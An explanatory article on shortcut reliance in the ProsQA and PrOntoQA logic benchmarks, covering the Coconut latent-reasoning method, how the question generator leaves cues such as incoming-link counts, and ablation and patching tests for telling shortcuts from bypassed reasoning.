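# Shortcut reliance in multi-step reasoning benchmarks such as ProsQA

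## The ProsQA benchmark and the models tested on it

A multi-step reasoning benchmark is a set of questions meant to be answerable only by linking several inferences. Researchers use these benchmarks to judge whether a language model can reason, usually by measuring the share of final answers it gets right. But a model may rely on shortcuts instead, such as patterns in the wording that correlate with the right option, in which case a high score is weak evidence of reasoning.

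ProsQA (Proof with Search Question-Answering) is a synthetic logic benchmark on which shortcut reliance has proved acute. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, together with Coconut, a method that trains a model to take its intermediate steps as vectors of numbers instead of written sentences. Their Coconut model answered 97% of the questions correctly, and they concluded that it was using the vectors to search through the possible inferences. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* that the vectors are mere placeholders. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) found in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* that such models almost always give the same answer on ProsQA when the vectors are left out. This could be because the model does the inference elsewhere in the network,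 or because it doesn't do the inference at all.

### What the questions look like

A ProsQA question is a list of invented facts followed by a choice between two options. One example in the appendix to Hao and colleagues' paper ends with the query "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" Before the query come 23 short sentences in jumbled order, such as "Tom is a dumpus" and "Every fompus is a yerpus". Sorted by subject, they amount to this:

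| Subject | Is a |
|---|---|
| Tom | terpus, dumpus |
| Alex | rempus |
| Davis | shumpus, fompus |
| Every terpus | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus |
| Every gerpus | brimpus, lorpus |
| Every brimpus | lempus |
| Every fompus | yerpus |
| Every shumpus | rempus, yimpus, timpus, boompus, rorpus |
| Every rempus | rorpus |
| Every rorpus | scrompus, yimpus |
| Every yimpus | boompus |
| Every boompus | timpus |

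The benchmark supplies a solution in three written steps:

1. Tom is a terpus.
2. Every terpus is a brimpus.
3. Every brimpus is a lempus.

So the answer is that Tom is a lempus. This is the intended chain, the sequence of inferences a solver is meant to make. Each inference is called a hop. Step 1 only copies a fact from the question, so the chain has two hops: Tom is a brimpus because he is a terpus, and he is a lempus because he is a brimpus.

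The question is hard in principle because the solver must choose the right route. Nothing follows from Tom being a dumpus. Four rules start from terpus. The one to lorpus goes no further, and the one to fompus ends a step later at yerpus. The route through gerpus reaches lempus but takes an extra step. Alex and Davis are each a scrompus, the wrong option, but it does not follow that Tom is one. A program generates every question as a random network of facts in which a path runs from the named individual to only one of the two options. Solutions take three to six steps.

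ProsQA is a harder relative of PrOntoQA, a true-or-false benchmark that Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built two years earlier. A PrOntoQA example from the same appendix concerns someone called Stella, who is a brimpus and a zumpus. The facts that matter, with their neighbours, are these:

- Zumpuses are gorpuses, grimpuses and fast.
- Gorpuses are rompuses, shumpuses and snowy.
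- Rompuses are yumpuses, wumpuses and transparent.
- Yumpuses are lorpuses, lempuses and feisty.
- Lorpuses are sterpuses, vumpuses and floral.

Eight other statements concern side branches, including that brimpuses are not luminous and that dumpuses are not floral. The question is whether "Stella is not floral" is true or false. It is false, because five hops lead from zumpus through gorpus, rompus, yumpus and lorpus to floral.

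The invented names keep a model from answering from memory, as it could if the question were about cats and mammals. Saparov and He also wanted to grade the proof and not just the answer, so they had GPT-3 and related models write out their steps, translated each sentence into formal logic and checked whether it followed from the ones before. Later uses of the format have partly lost this purpose. A model whose steps are vectors produces no sentences to translate, so the final answer is the main thing left to score, and other kinds of test are needed to determine how the model reached it.

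### From text to hidden states

The models in these studies are transformers, the standard design for language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes that design in full, but a few of its terms are enough here.

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, either a word or a piece of one. The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and sends the sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The smallest version of GPT-2, the model that appears most often in this literature, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each.

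A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers. An output layer then converts the last layer's hidden state *h* at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It computes softmax(*Wh*), where the weights *W* give each token a score and the softmax function rescales the scores to be positive and sum to one. The model emits a token, adds it to the input and begins the next pass.

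Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from general text and trains it further on examples of a particular task. In chain of thought (CoT), a model writes out reasoning steps as text before the answer. This lets readers see the steps, and it also adds computation. A single forward pass through GPT-2 is limited to 12 layers, but each written step is fed back in as input, so later passes can build on its result. A No-CoT model is trained only on questions and answers, so it has to do any inference within the few passes that produce the answer.

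### How Coconut works

Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, keeps this loop and drops the words from it. In ordinary generation the model converts its last hidden state into a token, and the embedding of that token becomes the next input. In Coconut's latent mode the last hidden state itself becomes the next input. Hao and colleagues call such a vector a continuous thought; the more common name is latent thought. A special token marks the start of latent mode and another marks its end. If the start marker stands at position *i*, the model's input runs

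e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₊₂, …

where e(x) is the embedding of token x and each h is the hidden state that the previous position produced. After the end marker the inputs are token embeddings again, and the model writes its answer.

A pretrained model has never received its own hidden states as input, so Hao and colleagues train it in stages. At stage *k* they delete the first *k* written steps of each solution and put latent thoughts in their place, one per step for ProsQA. For the question about Tom the training example changes as follows:

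- **Stage 0:** the question, three written steps, the answer.
- **Stage 1:** the question, one latent thought, the second and third written steps, the answer.
- **Stage 2:** the question, two latent thoughts, the third written step, the answer.
- **Stage 3:** the question, latent thoughts, the answer.

The longest ProsQA solutions have six steps, so training continues to stage 6, although a three-step solution has no text left to remove after stage 3. Each stage lasts five passes over the training data, except the last, which continues until the model has made 50 passes in total. At test time, the model always uses six latent thoughts, however long the solution is.

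Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct text. Coconut computes this loss only on the text after the latent thoughts, which consists of any remaining written steps and the answer. A latent thought has no correct value to match, so training shapes it only through its effect on the later text, using gradients (signals that indicate how to change each weight) that flow back through the vector. Hao and colleagues note that the objective does not push a latent thought to compress the sentence it replaced. They count this as an advantage because the model is free to find a better representation than language offers. But nothing in the loss requires the model to use its latent thoughts. The whole question stays in the input, and the positions that produce the answer can read it directly through attention.

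Three later methods also train models to reason in vectors, and they recur in the studies of ProsQA:

- **CODI:** Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train one model on written and latent reasoning together and pull its hidden states at the token just before the answer in latent mode towards those in written mode.
- **SIM-CoT:** Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, add a second decoder that has to reconstruct each written step from the matching latent thought, and they discard this decoder once training is over.
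- **CoLaR:** Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, train a model to predict the merged embeddings of several consecutive reasoning tokens at a time, and then use reinforcement learning to favour short chains that end in correct answers.

All four methods were still current as points of reference in September 2026, when *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) appeared.

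### The headline result and its first reading

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 17,886 ProsQA questions and tested it on 500 others. Each question has two options, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The CoT model scored 77.5%, the No-CoT model 76.7% and the Coconut model 97.0%. Coconut also generated fewer tokens per question than CoT, about 14 (including latent thoughts) compared with 49.

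Coconut's lead on ProsQA attracted the attention, but the other two results are also odd. The answers are supposed to require a chain of inferences, yet writing the chain out improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, well inside the margin of error, and a model trained without reasoning steps got three in four questions right. PrOntoQA looked even easier, with 93.8% for No-CoT and 98.8% for CoT. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the results followed the expected pattern, with 16.5% accuracy without written steps, 42.9% with them, and 34.1% for Coconut.

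Other groups have since trained the same kinds of model on ProsQA. Besides Dilgren and Wiegreffe they include Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, and Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. Their accuracies, in per cent, stand beside the originals here, with a dash where a study reports no No-CoT model:

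| Study | Base model | No-CoT | CoT | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-2 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 97.0 |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | GPT-2 | 76.0 | 74.2 | 98.0 |
| Aswal and colleagues | GPT-2 | – | 79.0 | 98.0 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | GPT-2 | – | 85.3 | 99.0 |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Llama-3.2-1B | 87.8 | 95.2 | 97.6 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | SmolLM2-1.7B | – | 98.3 | 100.0 |

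Coconut's score stays high on every model tested, but its lead over CoT shrinks from between 14 and 24 points on GPT-2 to about two points on the larger models. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from how badly GPT-2 writes out its chains, rather than from a general advantage of latent reasoning.

Hao and colleagues explained the gap by breadth-first search, which explores a network level by level and keeps every branch open until one reaches the target. Starting from Tom, it would first hold terpus and dumpus, then fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus, and then yerpus and lempus, one of which is an answer option. A written step names a single concept, so a CoT model has to choose a branch early. If it writes that Tom is a fompus, that branch leads to a dead end, and Hao and colleagues observed that in such positions their CoT model often produced a rule that was not in the question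 or finished at a concept that was not one of the options. A vector can in principle represent several candidates at once. They argued that this helps because concepts are easier to evaluate the closer they are to the target, so a model that postpones its choice can choose more easily. Their evidence was the probabilities the model gave to candidate concepts when they switched it back to writing after one or two latent thoughts.

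The accuracies alone do not show that Coconut searches, because a model with any other reliable way of picking the right option would also score about 97%. Coconut also differs from No-CoT both in having latent thoughts at test time and in having learned from written solutions during training, and either difference could account for the 20-point gap. Hao and colleagues trained control variants that provide evidence about the cause of this gap.

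All these experiments use small research models. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and the SmolLM2 models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use have between 135 million and 1.7 billion. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR on GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama. Hao and colleagues also tested Coconut on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but only on GSM8K, where its gains over No-CoT shrank to 5.7 and 1.4 points. They suggested that a larger model's long training on language may make the move to latent reasoning harder. The ProsQA models are also specialized, because researchers usually fine-tune a separate copy for each benchmark. Findings about how these models use their latent thoughts may therefore not apply to frontier systems, which are far larger and learn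 from a far wider range of tasks.

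## What counts as a shortcut, and which argument it undermines

Researchers who study ProsQA use the word "shortcut" for two different faults. A model may pick the right option by a rule unrelated to the chain of facts, or it may make the right inferences outside the steps it produces. Either model could score 97%, but only the first lacks the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

### Defining a shortcut

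The standard definition of a shortcut comes mainly from work on image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) treats a trained network as a decision rule that maps inputs to outputs, and sorts rules by which examples they work on. Some rules work only on the training examples. A shortcut also works on new examples from the same source, but fails on examples that differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution works on those too.

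In their toy experiment, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned the locations and not the shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller, so a score on pictures of that kind could not show which of the three rules the network had learned.

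ProsQA has the same weakness, because one program generates both the training and the test questions. A score of 97% on the test set rules out a model that has merely stored its training answers, but it does not rule out a shortcut. The definition can at least be more exact here than for pictures. Call a question valid if it has ProsQA's form and only one of its two options follows from the facts. A shortcut is then a rule that

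- reliably gives the right answer on the questions that the program generates,
- does not carry out the intended chain, and
- gives the wrong answer on some other valid questions.

The second condition is needed because a model can fail on other problems without relying on a shortcut. For example, a model that correctly follows chains of up to six steps may have too few layers to follow ten, which would be a limit on its capacity.

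### What a shortcut is not

A surface cue is a feature of the questions, whereas a shortcut is a rule that a model follows. Geirhos and colleagues call the cue a shortcut opportunity, which a model may never take. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report a word-frequency cue in PrOntoQA that models could exploit, but they don't claim that models do. To test whether a model relies on a cue, researchers can build examples in which the cue and the intended feature point to different answers. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label an elephant.

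A solver can also depart from the benchmark's own solution without taking a shortcut. For the question about Tom, it can search backward from the options instead of forward from Tom. The only rule that ends at lempus starts from brimpus, the rules that end at brimpus start from terpus and gerpus, and Tom is a terpus. This method works on every valid question, and so does elimination. The facts connect scrompus to Alex and Davis but not to Tom, so the answer must be lempus. Elimination does not prove that Tom is a lempus, and it would give a wrong answer if neither option followed from the facts, but ProsQA's format excludes such questions.

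Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a likely case of this in arithmetic. One problem asks how many crabs three people own, and the benchmark's solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76 before adding 46. Their Coconut model's latent thoughts seem to contain 36 and 46 but not 76, as if the model added all three numbers at once. That is sound arithmetic, but an automatic search for the benchmark's steps counts it as a failure.

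*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" even for methods that are exactly right. An automaton is a machine that updates its state once per input symbol, and a shortcut is a network that reproduces the machine's states over T symbols with far fewer than T layers. For example, if each symbol either flips a switch or leaves it alone, a network can add up all the flips at once and check whether the total is odd. More generally, it can combine the updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of T. A network could treat ProsQA in the same way, merging "every terpus is a brimpus" and "every brimpus is a lempus" into one rule before it considers Tom. It would still do the inference, but in a different order. In practice the two senses of "shortcut" can overlap, because the solutions the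 paper's transformers learned generalised poorly to sequence lengths outside the training data.

A model that has memorised whole training questions fails on new ones, which is overfitting and not a shortcut, whereas learned associations between words can help a model do well even on new questions. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended reasoning first finds her birth year, 1984, but a model might answer "United States" only because that name often appears near hers. They consider a shortcut possible whenever part of the question is enough to get the answer, and treat this as separate from whether the model writes down intermediate steps. ProsQA uses invented names, so a model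 has few such associations to use.

A written explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes the computation behind an answer. For example, a CoT model might reach the answer lempus some other way and then write a proof that fits. Unfaithfulness is different from taking a shortcut, because the inference behind an unfaithful explanation may still be sound, and a No-CoT model can take a shortcut without explaining anything. Latent thoughts aren't statements, so they can't be unfaithful in this sense, though a researcher who translates them into words can get the translation wrong.

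### Four models with the same score

In a hypothetical example, four Coconut models each answer 97% of ProsQA questions correctly, and the right option usually appears more often in the question than the wrong one.

- **The word-counting model** picks the option that appears more often.
- **The one-pass model** traces the whole path from Tom to lempus inside a single forward pass and ignores its latent thoughts.
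- **The latent-search model** finds the path in its latent thoughts and has no other way to reach the answer.
- **The redundant model** runs the one-pass method and the latent search in parallel, and either would be enough.

The word-counting model takes a shortcut. The one-pass model does not, because it makes every inference in the chain, but its answer does not depend on the steps it produces, which is a bypass. The two faults are independent. The word-counting model has both, and the latent-search model has neither. A model that used its latent thoughts to tally words would take a shortcut but not a bypass, since it would need its steps but make no inferences.

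Three tests can distinguish the four models. The first uses valid questions in which the wrong option appears more often than the correct one. The second removes the latent thoughts to see whether the output changes. Removing or replacing part of a computation in this way is called ablation. The third keeps the latent thoughts but stops the answer positions from attending to the question, so information about Tom can reach them only through the latent thoughts.

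| Model | Misleading word count | Latent thoughts removed | Answer cut off from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-counting | Wrong | Still right | Falls to chance |
| One-pass | Right | Still right | Falls to chance |
| Latent-search | Right | Falls to chance | Still right |
| Redundant | Right | Still right | Still right |

Questions with a misleading word count distinguish the word-counting model from all the others. Removing the latent thoughts distinguishes the latent-search model from the one-pass and redundant models. To distinguish the last two, an experimenter has to prevent the model from using the question directly when it produces the answer.

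Even that may not be enough, because a one-pass model could find the answer while it processes the question and leave a copy in latent thoughts that it does not need. An experimenter can check for this by changing an intermediate step. If a latent thought holds brimpus and they overwrite it with fompus, a real search should continue from fompus to yerpus, whereas a copied answer has no intermediate step to overwrite. The usual technique is activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another to see how much of the first run's answer it restores.

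Aswal and colleagues consider the redundant model a plausible description of real networks, which often contain several circuits that compute the same thing. They argue that if accuracy stays high after an ablation, the model may be unable to use its latent thoughts, or it may be falling back on another circuit. They therefore measure how much influence latent thoughts have rather than sorting them strictly into used and bypassed.

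The word-counting and one-pass models also have real counterparts. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on problems such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. The models had to give the last value without writing any steps. When the equations always came in order, the model solved every test problem of up to five steps, the maximum in its training data, and nearly 90% of those with seven. Activation patching indicated that it computed each intermediate value in turn and passed it on to deeper layers.

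A model that trained on shuffled equations learned to combine the numbers into one expression, such as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4. This works unless a variable follows a minus sign, as in b = 3 − a. On five-step problems with the equations in order, its accuracy was 92% when no equation had that form, 20% when one did and 4% when two did. The accuracy of the model that trained on ordered equations changed only slightly with the number of such equations. Comparing accuracy on these problems distinguished the two models, which no experiment on written steps could have done because neither model wrote any.

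Lin and colleagues nevertheless describe both models as relying on shortcuts. When the equations are in order, each variable comes from the equation just before, so the model never has to look for it. This makes the method a shortcut only if finding the next premise is part of the intended chain. In ProsQA it is, because the facts are jumbled.

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) found some evidence of one-pass inference in large pretrained models too, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For some types of relation, there was strong evidence that models take both hops, which in this example means identifying Stevie Wonder and then using stored facts about his mother. Evidence for the second hop was only moderate on average. Two hops through memorised facts are also very different from a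 six-step path through a jumbled list.

### How the two faults get confused

Cui and colleagues define shortcut behaviour as high accuracy without reliance on latent reasoning, which describes a bypass. They then suggest that accuracy on ProsQA holds up without latent thoughts because of surface cues, which would be a shortcut. The one-pass model would have produced the same result without any cue. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use "shortcut solution" for finding the answer in one forward pass and copying it through the latent thoughts. They acknowledge that the model may have internalised the reasoning steps and that their results do not address this. Zhang and colleagues start with separate hypotheses about bypasses and shortcuts but take both as signs that Coconut's reasoning is not genuine, even though they also suggest that the base model probably does the reasoning directly.

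Geirhos and colleagues borrow Morgan's Canon from animal psychology and advise researchers not to credit a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning is an adequate explanation. Counting words is surely easier to learn than a six-step search, so there is still reason to suspect a shortcut. But a shortcut adequately explains Coconut's score only if someone can name the rule and show that it gets close to 97% on ProsQA. Without that, the principle justifies caution but is not evidence that the model counts words.

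### From a high score to step-by-step reasoning

ProsQA scores are meant to support, roughly, the argument that because Coconut scores 97%, far above a No-CoT model, it must be reasoning step by step in its latent thoughts. This argument needs five premises.

1. No rule answers the questions reliably without the chain.
2. The answer needs the model's steps.
3. The content of the steps affects the answer.
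4. That content is the intended chain.
5. The gain in accuracy comes from steps that the model takes at inference, when it answers a question, and not from its training.

Premise 1 is about the benchmark rather than the model. If it is false, the word-counting model would score as well as the latent-search model, so the score would give no reason to prefer either explanation. Coconut might still not be taking a shortcut, but the score could not rule one out. "The chain" has to include backward search and elimination here; otherwise, the premise is false simply because those methods can also find the answer.

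Premise 2 excludes the one-pass model. If the questions require the chain and the model answers them without its steps, it must be doing the inference somewhere else. So if we accept premise 1, a model that keeps its accuracy without latent thoughts is evidence of reasoning in a single pass. It suggests an absence of reasoning only if we have separate grounds for rejecting premise 1. Premise 2 also excludes the redundant model, which does search in its latent thoughts. That is right if the aim is to attribute the score to the steps, but too strict if the aim is only to establish that a search takes place.

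Premise 3 is separate because steps can be necessary even when their content doesn't affect the answer. Each latent thought gives the network another position at which to compute, and a model might need those positions but give the same answer whatever vectors it received there. Swapping in latent thoughts from a different question tests for this, because it changes the content but keeps the number of positions the same. Conversely, the redundant model doesn't need its latent thoughts, but misleading ones might still lead it to choose the wrong option.

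Content that affects the answer may still not be the intended chain. It could be a tally of words or an already computed answer being passed to the output. Reading "brimpus" off a vector is also not enough to establish premise 4, because a network can hold information it never uses. For this reason, Dilgren and Wiegreffe call the evidence from their decoded steps correlational. Better evidence would be showing that changing "brimpus" to another concept changes the answer in the way the facts imply.

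Premise 5 concerns Coconut's lead over No-CoT. Training on written solutions may have taught Coconut inferences that it can make in a single pass, so it should be compared with a model that had the same training but answers directly. If that model also scored 97%, the latent thoughts would have contributed nothing to the gain, even if Coconut used them whenever they were present. Premise 5 is necessary for the claim that latent reasoning makes Coconut more accurate, but not for the claim that Coconut reasons in steps.

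## How ProsQA and PrOntoQA questions are built and what cues they leave

A program generates ProsQA's questions using random choices. If those choices leave a regular difference between the right option and the wrong one, a model can learn that difference and answer without following the chain of reasoning. Hao and colleagues anticipated this and took two precautions, but at least one such difference remains.

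### The program behind ProsQA

The program builds a network of nodes, then turns it into sentences. A link from one node to another becomes a sentence such as "Every terpus is a brimpus", where terpus is the parent and brimpus the child. A node's descendants are all the nodes reachable from it by following links forward.

The network starts with two unconnected nodes. The first will be the person in the query, and the second is a rival whose descendants will supply the wrong option. In the question about Tom, the rival is Davis or Alex. The program then adds one node at a time:

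1. It draws the number of parents from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5. About 22% of new nodes get no parent, 33% get one, 25% get two and 19% get three or more.
2. It decides which existing nodes can be parents. With probability 0.35 it rules out the rival and all the rival's descendants. With probability 0.35 it rules out the queried person and all of that person's descendants. Otherwise it allows any node.
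3. It picks the parents at random, giving a node that lies *d* links below a root a weight of 1.5*d* + 1. A node three links down has 5.5 times a root's chance of becoming a parent, which makes for longer chains.
4. It adds the links and records whether the new node descends from the queried person, the rival, both or neither.

Once the graph is built, nodes without parents become people and the rest get invented concept names. Both answer options are leaves (nodes with no children). The right one descends from the queried person but not from a second person, and the reverse is true of the wrong one.

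The resulting networks average 23 nodes and 36 links. The shortest path from the person to the right option averages 3.8 links, with an average of 1.6 such paths per question. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) reports that the benchmark's solution has three steps for 202 of the 500 test questions, four for 217, five for 69 and six for 12. So 84% of the questions have solutions of at most four steps, which is short for a test of search.

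The two options in the query are shuffled so that a model gains nothing by always choosing the first. The 0.35/0.35 split in step 2 keeps the two families of nodes separate, which guarantees that only one option is correct. It also keeps the families about equally large, so a model cannot simply choose the option from the bigger one.

But keeping the families apart also tends to place the wrong option far from the queried person, even for a solver that ignores the direction of the links, because the families have so few points of contact. The first node to descend from both roots can appear only in the 30% of cases where any parent is allowed, and only if the node has at least two parents, which happens 44% of the time. Until such a node exists, each new node has at most a 13% chance of joining the families in this way.

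### Cues in two ProsQA questions

The question about Tom asks whether he is a lempus (right) or a scrompus (wrong). Cui and colleagues print another ProsQA question, which asks whether Eva is a gerpus (right) or a boompus (wrong). Its 16 facts amount to this:

| Subject | Is a |
|---|---|
| Eva | sterpus, zumpus |
| Max | rorpus |
| Tom | storpus, boompus |
| Every sterpus | zumpus, timpus |
| Every zumpus | timpus, jompus |
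| Every timpus | lorpus, tumpus |
| Every jompus | terpus, rorpus |
| Every tumpus | terpus |
| Every terpus | gerpus |
| Every storpus | boompus |

The shortest chain runs from Eva through zumpus, jompus and terpus to gerpus. Two simple measurements compare the options without following that chain:

| Question | Option | Mentions in the facts | Links from the person, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|
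| Tom | lempus (right) | 1 | 3 |
| Tom | scrompus (wrong) | 1 | 6 |
| Eva | gerpus (right) | 1 | 4 |
| Eva | boompus (wrong) | 2 | no connection |

Counting mentions doesn't identify the answer for Tom, because each option occurs once in the facts. For Eva, the right option is mentioned less often, so a model that picked the more frequent word would be wrong. Both options are leaves, so they never appear as the subject of a fact, and an option's number of mentions equals its number of incoming links.

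Choosing the closer option gives the right answer in both questions. Tom's part of the network connects to the rest only at fompus, because every terpus is a fompus and so is Davis. The shortest undirected route from Tom to scrompus goes through terpus, fompus, Davis, shumpus and rorpus, and it follows the link from Davis to fompus backwards. That makes the route invalid as an inference about Tom, but a solver that ignored direction and chose the closer option would still answer lempus.

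The closeness rule would be a shortcut, because it fails on other valid questions. Suppose we delete "Every terpus is a brimpus" from the facts about Tom and add "Alex is a dumpus" and "Alex is a scrompus". Tom is then four links from lempus (through terpus, gerpus and brimpus) and three from scrompus (through dumpus and Alex). He is still a lempus and not a scrompus, so the rule gives the wrong answer.

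These two examples show that a cue is available, but not whether any model uses it. Measuring distance may not be much easier for a transformer than following the links in the right direction, since both require it to connect several sentences.

### The most-children rule in PrOntoQA

PrOntoQA leaves a cue that is easier to state. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a solver can answer every question in it by always moving to the child that has the most children of its own, until it reaches a concept with the property in question. They illustrate this with a question about someone called Max, which asks whether "Max is not wooden" is true or false. Max is a vumpus and a lorpus. The choices from there are as follows, counting only children that are concepts and not properties such as "windy":

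| Current position | Child with more children | Other child |
|---|---|---|
| Max | vumpus (2 children, 4 mentions) | lorpus (1 child, 3 mentions) |
| vumpus | brimpus (2 children, 4 mentions) | lempus (no children, 2 mentions) |
| brimpus | grimpus (2 children, 4 mentions) | zumpus (no children, 2 mentions) |
| grimpus | shumpus (2 children, 4 mentions) | rompus (no children, 2 mentions) |
| shumpus | numpus (2 children, 4 mentions) | gorpus (no children, 2 mentions) |

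The facts include "Numpuses are not wooden", so the statement is true. In the table, the child with more children is also mentioned more often, so a model could choose each branch by counting words.

The rule removes the need for search in PrOntoQA, ProsQA's predecessor, because the solver never has to explore a branch and come back. A model that used the rule would still pass through the same five concepts as the benchmark's solution, so it would make the inferences and take a shortcut only in how it chose between them. That shortcut still matters when PrOntoQA is used as a test of planning.

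A solver could also skip the chain by following a shorter rule and trusting the fact about whichever concept occurs more often. Only two facts in Max's question mention wood: numpuses are not wooden and yumpuses are. Numpuses occur in four facts and yumpuses only in that one, so the solver could answer "true" without knowing anything about Max. The rule also works for the question about Stella, where lorpuses are floral and occur in four facts, while dumpuses are not floral and occur in one. Two examples are too few to show that the rule works throughout PrOntoQA.

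The most-children rule happens to solve both ProsQA questions too. From Tom, it gives a path through terpus, gerpus and brimpus to lempus, one link longer than necessary. From Eva, it produces several ties, but all the tied options eventually lead to gerpus. However, ProsQA's networks are less regular than PrOntoQA's, and the rule would give a wrong path if a dead end had many branches.

### Reading No-CoT accuracy against chance

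A model that guessed on 500 questions would rarely score more than four or five points above or below 50%. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's runs, the no-CoT models scored 76.0% (GPT-2) and 87.8% (Llama). Luck can't explain these scores, and neither can a preference for one position, because the options come in random order, so the models must be using something in the facts.

If a model reliably answers a share *p* of the questions correctly and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. GPT-2's 76.0% then corresponds to reliably answering 52% of the questions correctly, and Llama's 87.8% to about 76%.

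One would expect this from a model that makes real inferences but only over short chains. A model that solved every three-step question and guessed on the others would score 70.2%, and one that also solved every four-step question would score 91.9%. Both observed scores lie between those values. But a cue that points to the right option in most questions could produce the same scores. Breaking the scores down by chain length would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a model with limited depth should fall to chance on the longest chains. However, a cue could also happen to weaken as chains get longer.

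Inference in a single pass is possible in principle. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer that spreads information about reachability through a network layer by layer and then scores each possible next node *v*:

z(v) = F(v) + B·A(v) − 2B·m(v) − B

Here F(v) is positive only if *v* lies within a set number of links of the goal, A(v) is 1 if *v* is a child of the current node and 0 otherwise, m(v) counts earlier visits to *v*, and B is at least as large as any value of F. For an unvisited child, the terms in B cancel and the score is F(v), which is positive exactly when the child is within that many links of the goal. For any other node, the score is zero or negative. A transformer can therefore check several links ahead without writing out intermediate steps, but that does not mean that GPT-2 learns to do so from 17,886 questions.

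Some evidence suggests that GPT-2 trained only on answers reaches about 76% and no more. Hao and colleagues' ordinary No-CoT model scored 76.7%. A version with fixed "pause" tokens between question and answer, which give the model more positions to compute in, scored 75.9%. Coconut scored 76.1% when trained with latent thoughts from the start and never with written steps. These three models differ in how much they can compute before answering, yet their scores are almost identical, which suggests that they all learned something similar.

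GPT-2 can score above 76% without reasoning steps at test time. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained single models to answer in three modes: directly, after written steps, or after latent thoughts. In direct mode, the GPT-2 version that used Coconut for its latent mode scored 94.2%, and the Llama version scored 99.8%. Learning from written solutions evidently helps, but it could be teaching the model either to infer or to use a better cue.

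The question format also makes partial success easy, since copying one of the listed options at random scores 50% on ProsQA. Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Learn Your Own Thoughts* that when a prompt lists the possible answers, a model can learn to copy one of them without working anything out. On their graph problems, training got stuck at this stage unless they hid the candidates in some of the examples.

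### Which cue do trained models use?

Cui and colleagues suggest that ProsQA's simple logic and repetitive patterns make surface cues easy to exploit, but they don't name a specific cue. No study has yet identified which cue, if any, the fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama models use. The closest is *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026), which rebuilt the dataset and trained small four-layer transformers on it from scratch.

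They found that ProsQA's method of generating networks tends to give the right option fewer incoming links than the wrong one, as in the question about Eva. Because the options are leaves, the right option also tends to appear less often in the facts, so a word count can hint at the answer. Neither of Hao and colleagues' precautions addresses this cue.

The pseudocode treats the two roots alike, so the imbalance probably arises when the program chooses the options. In the test questions, the right option is always at least three links from the queried person, but the pseudocode sets no such minimum for the wrong option and its root. A concept with many parents is more likely to have one near the top of the network, and one such parent makes its shortest path too short. If each parent independently had a 70% chance of being far enough down, a concept with one parent would qualify 70% of the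 time, one with two parents 49% and one with three parents 34%. Selecting right options by distance would therefore favour concepts with few incoming links.

To see whether models use the imbalance, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of questions that differ only in the number of links into each option. They redirected one or two links that were outside the solution path, pointing them to the right option in one version and to the wrong option in the other. In the question about Tom, for example, one could change "Every shumpus is a timpus" to "Every shumpus is a lempus" or to "Every shumpus is a scrompus". Tom is not a shumpus, so he is a lempus either way, and a model that follows the facts should give that answer to both versions.

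The No-CoT model and the model with pause tokens were both much more accurate when the right option had fewer incoming links. Changing the number of incoming links hardly affected the CoT model, but it tended to choose a first concept for its written chain that had few incoming and many outgoing links. Reversing that pattern disrupted both its first step and its answer. The models with latent thoughts were much less sensitive to either change.

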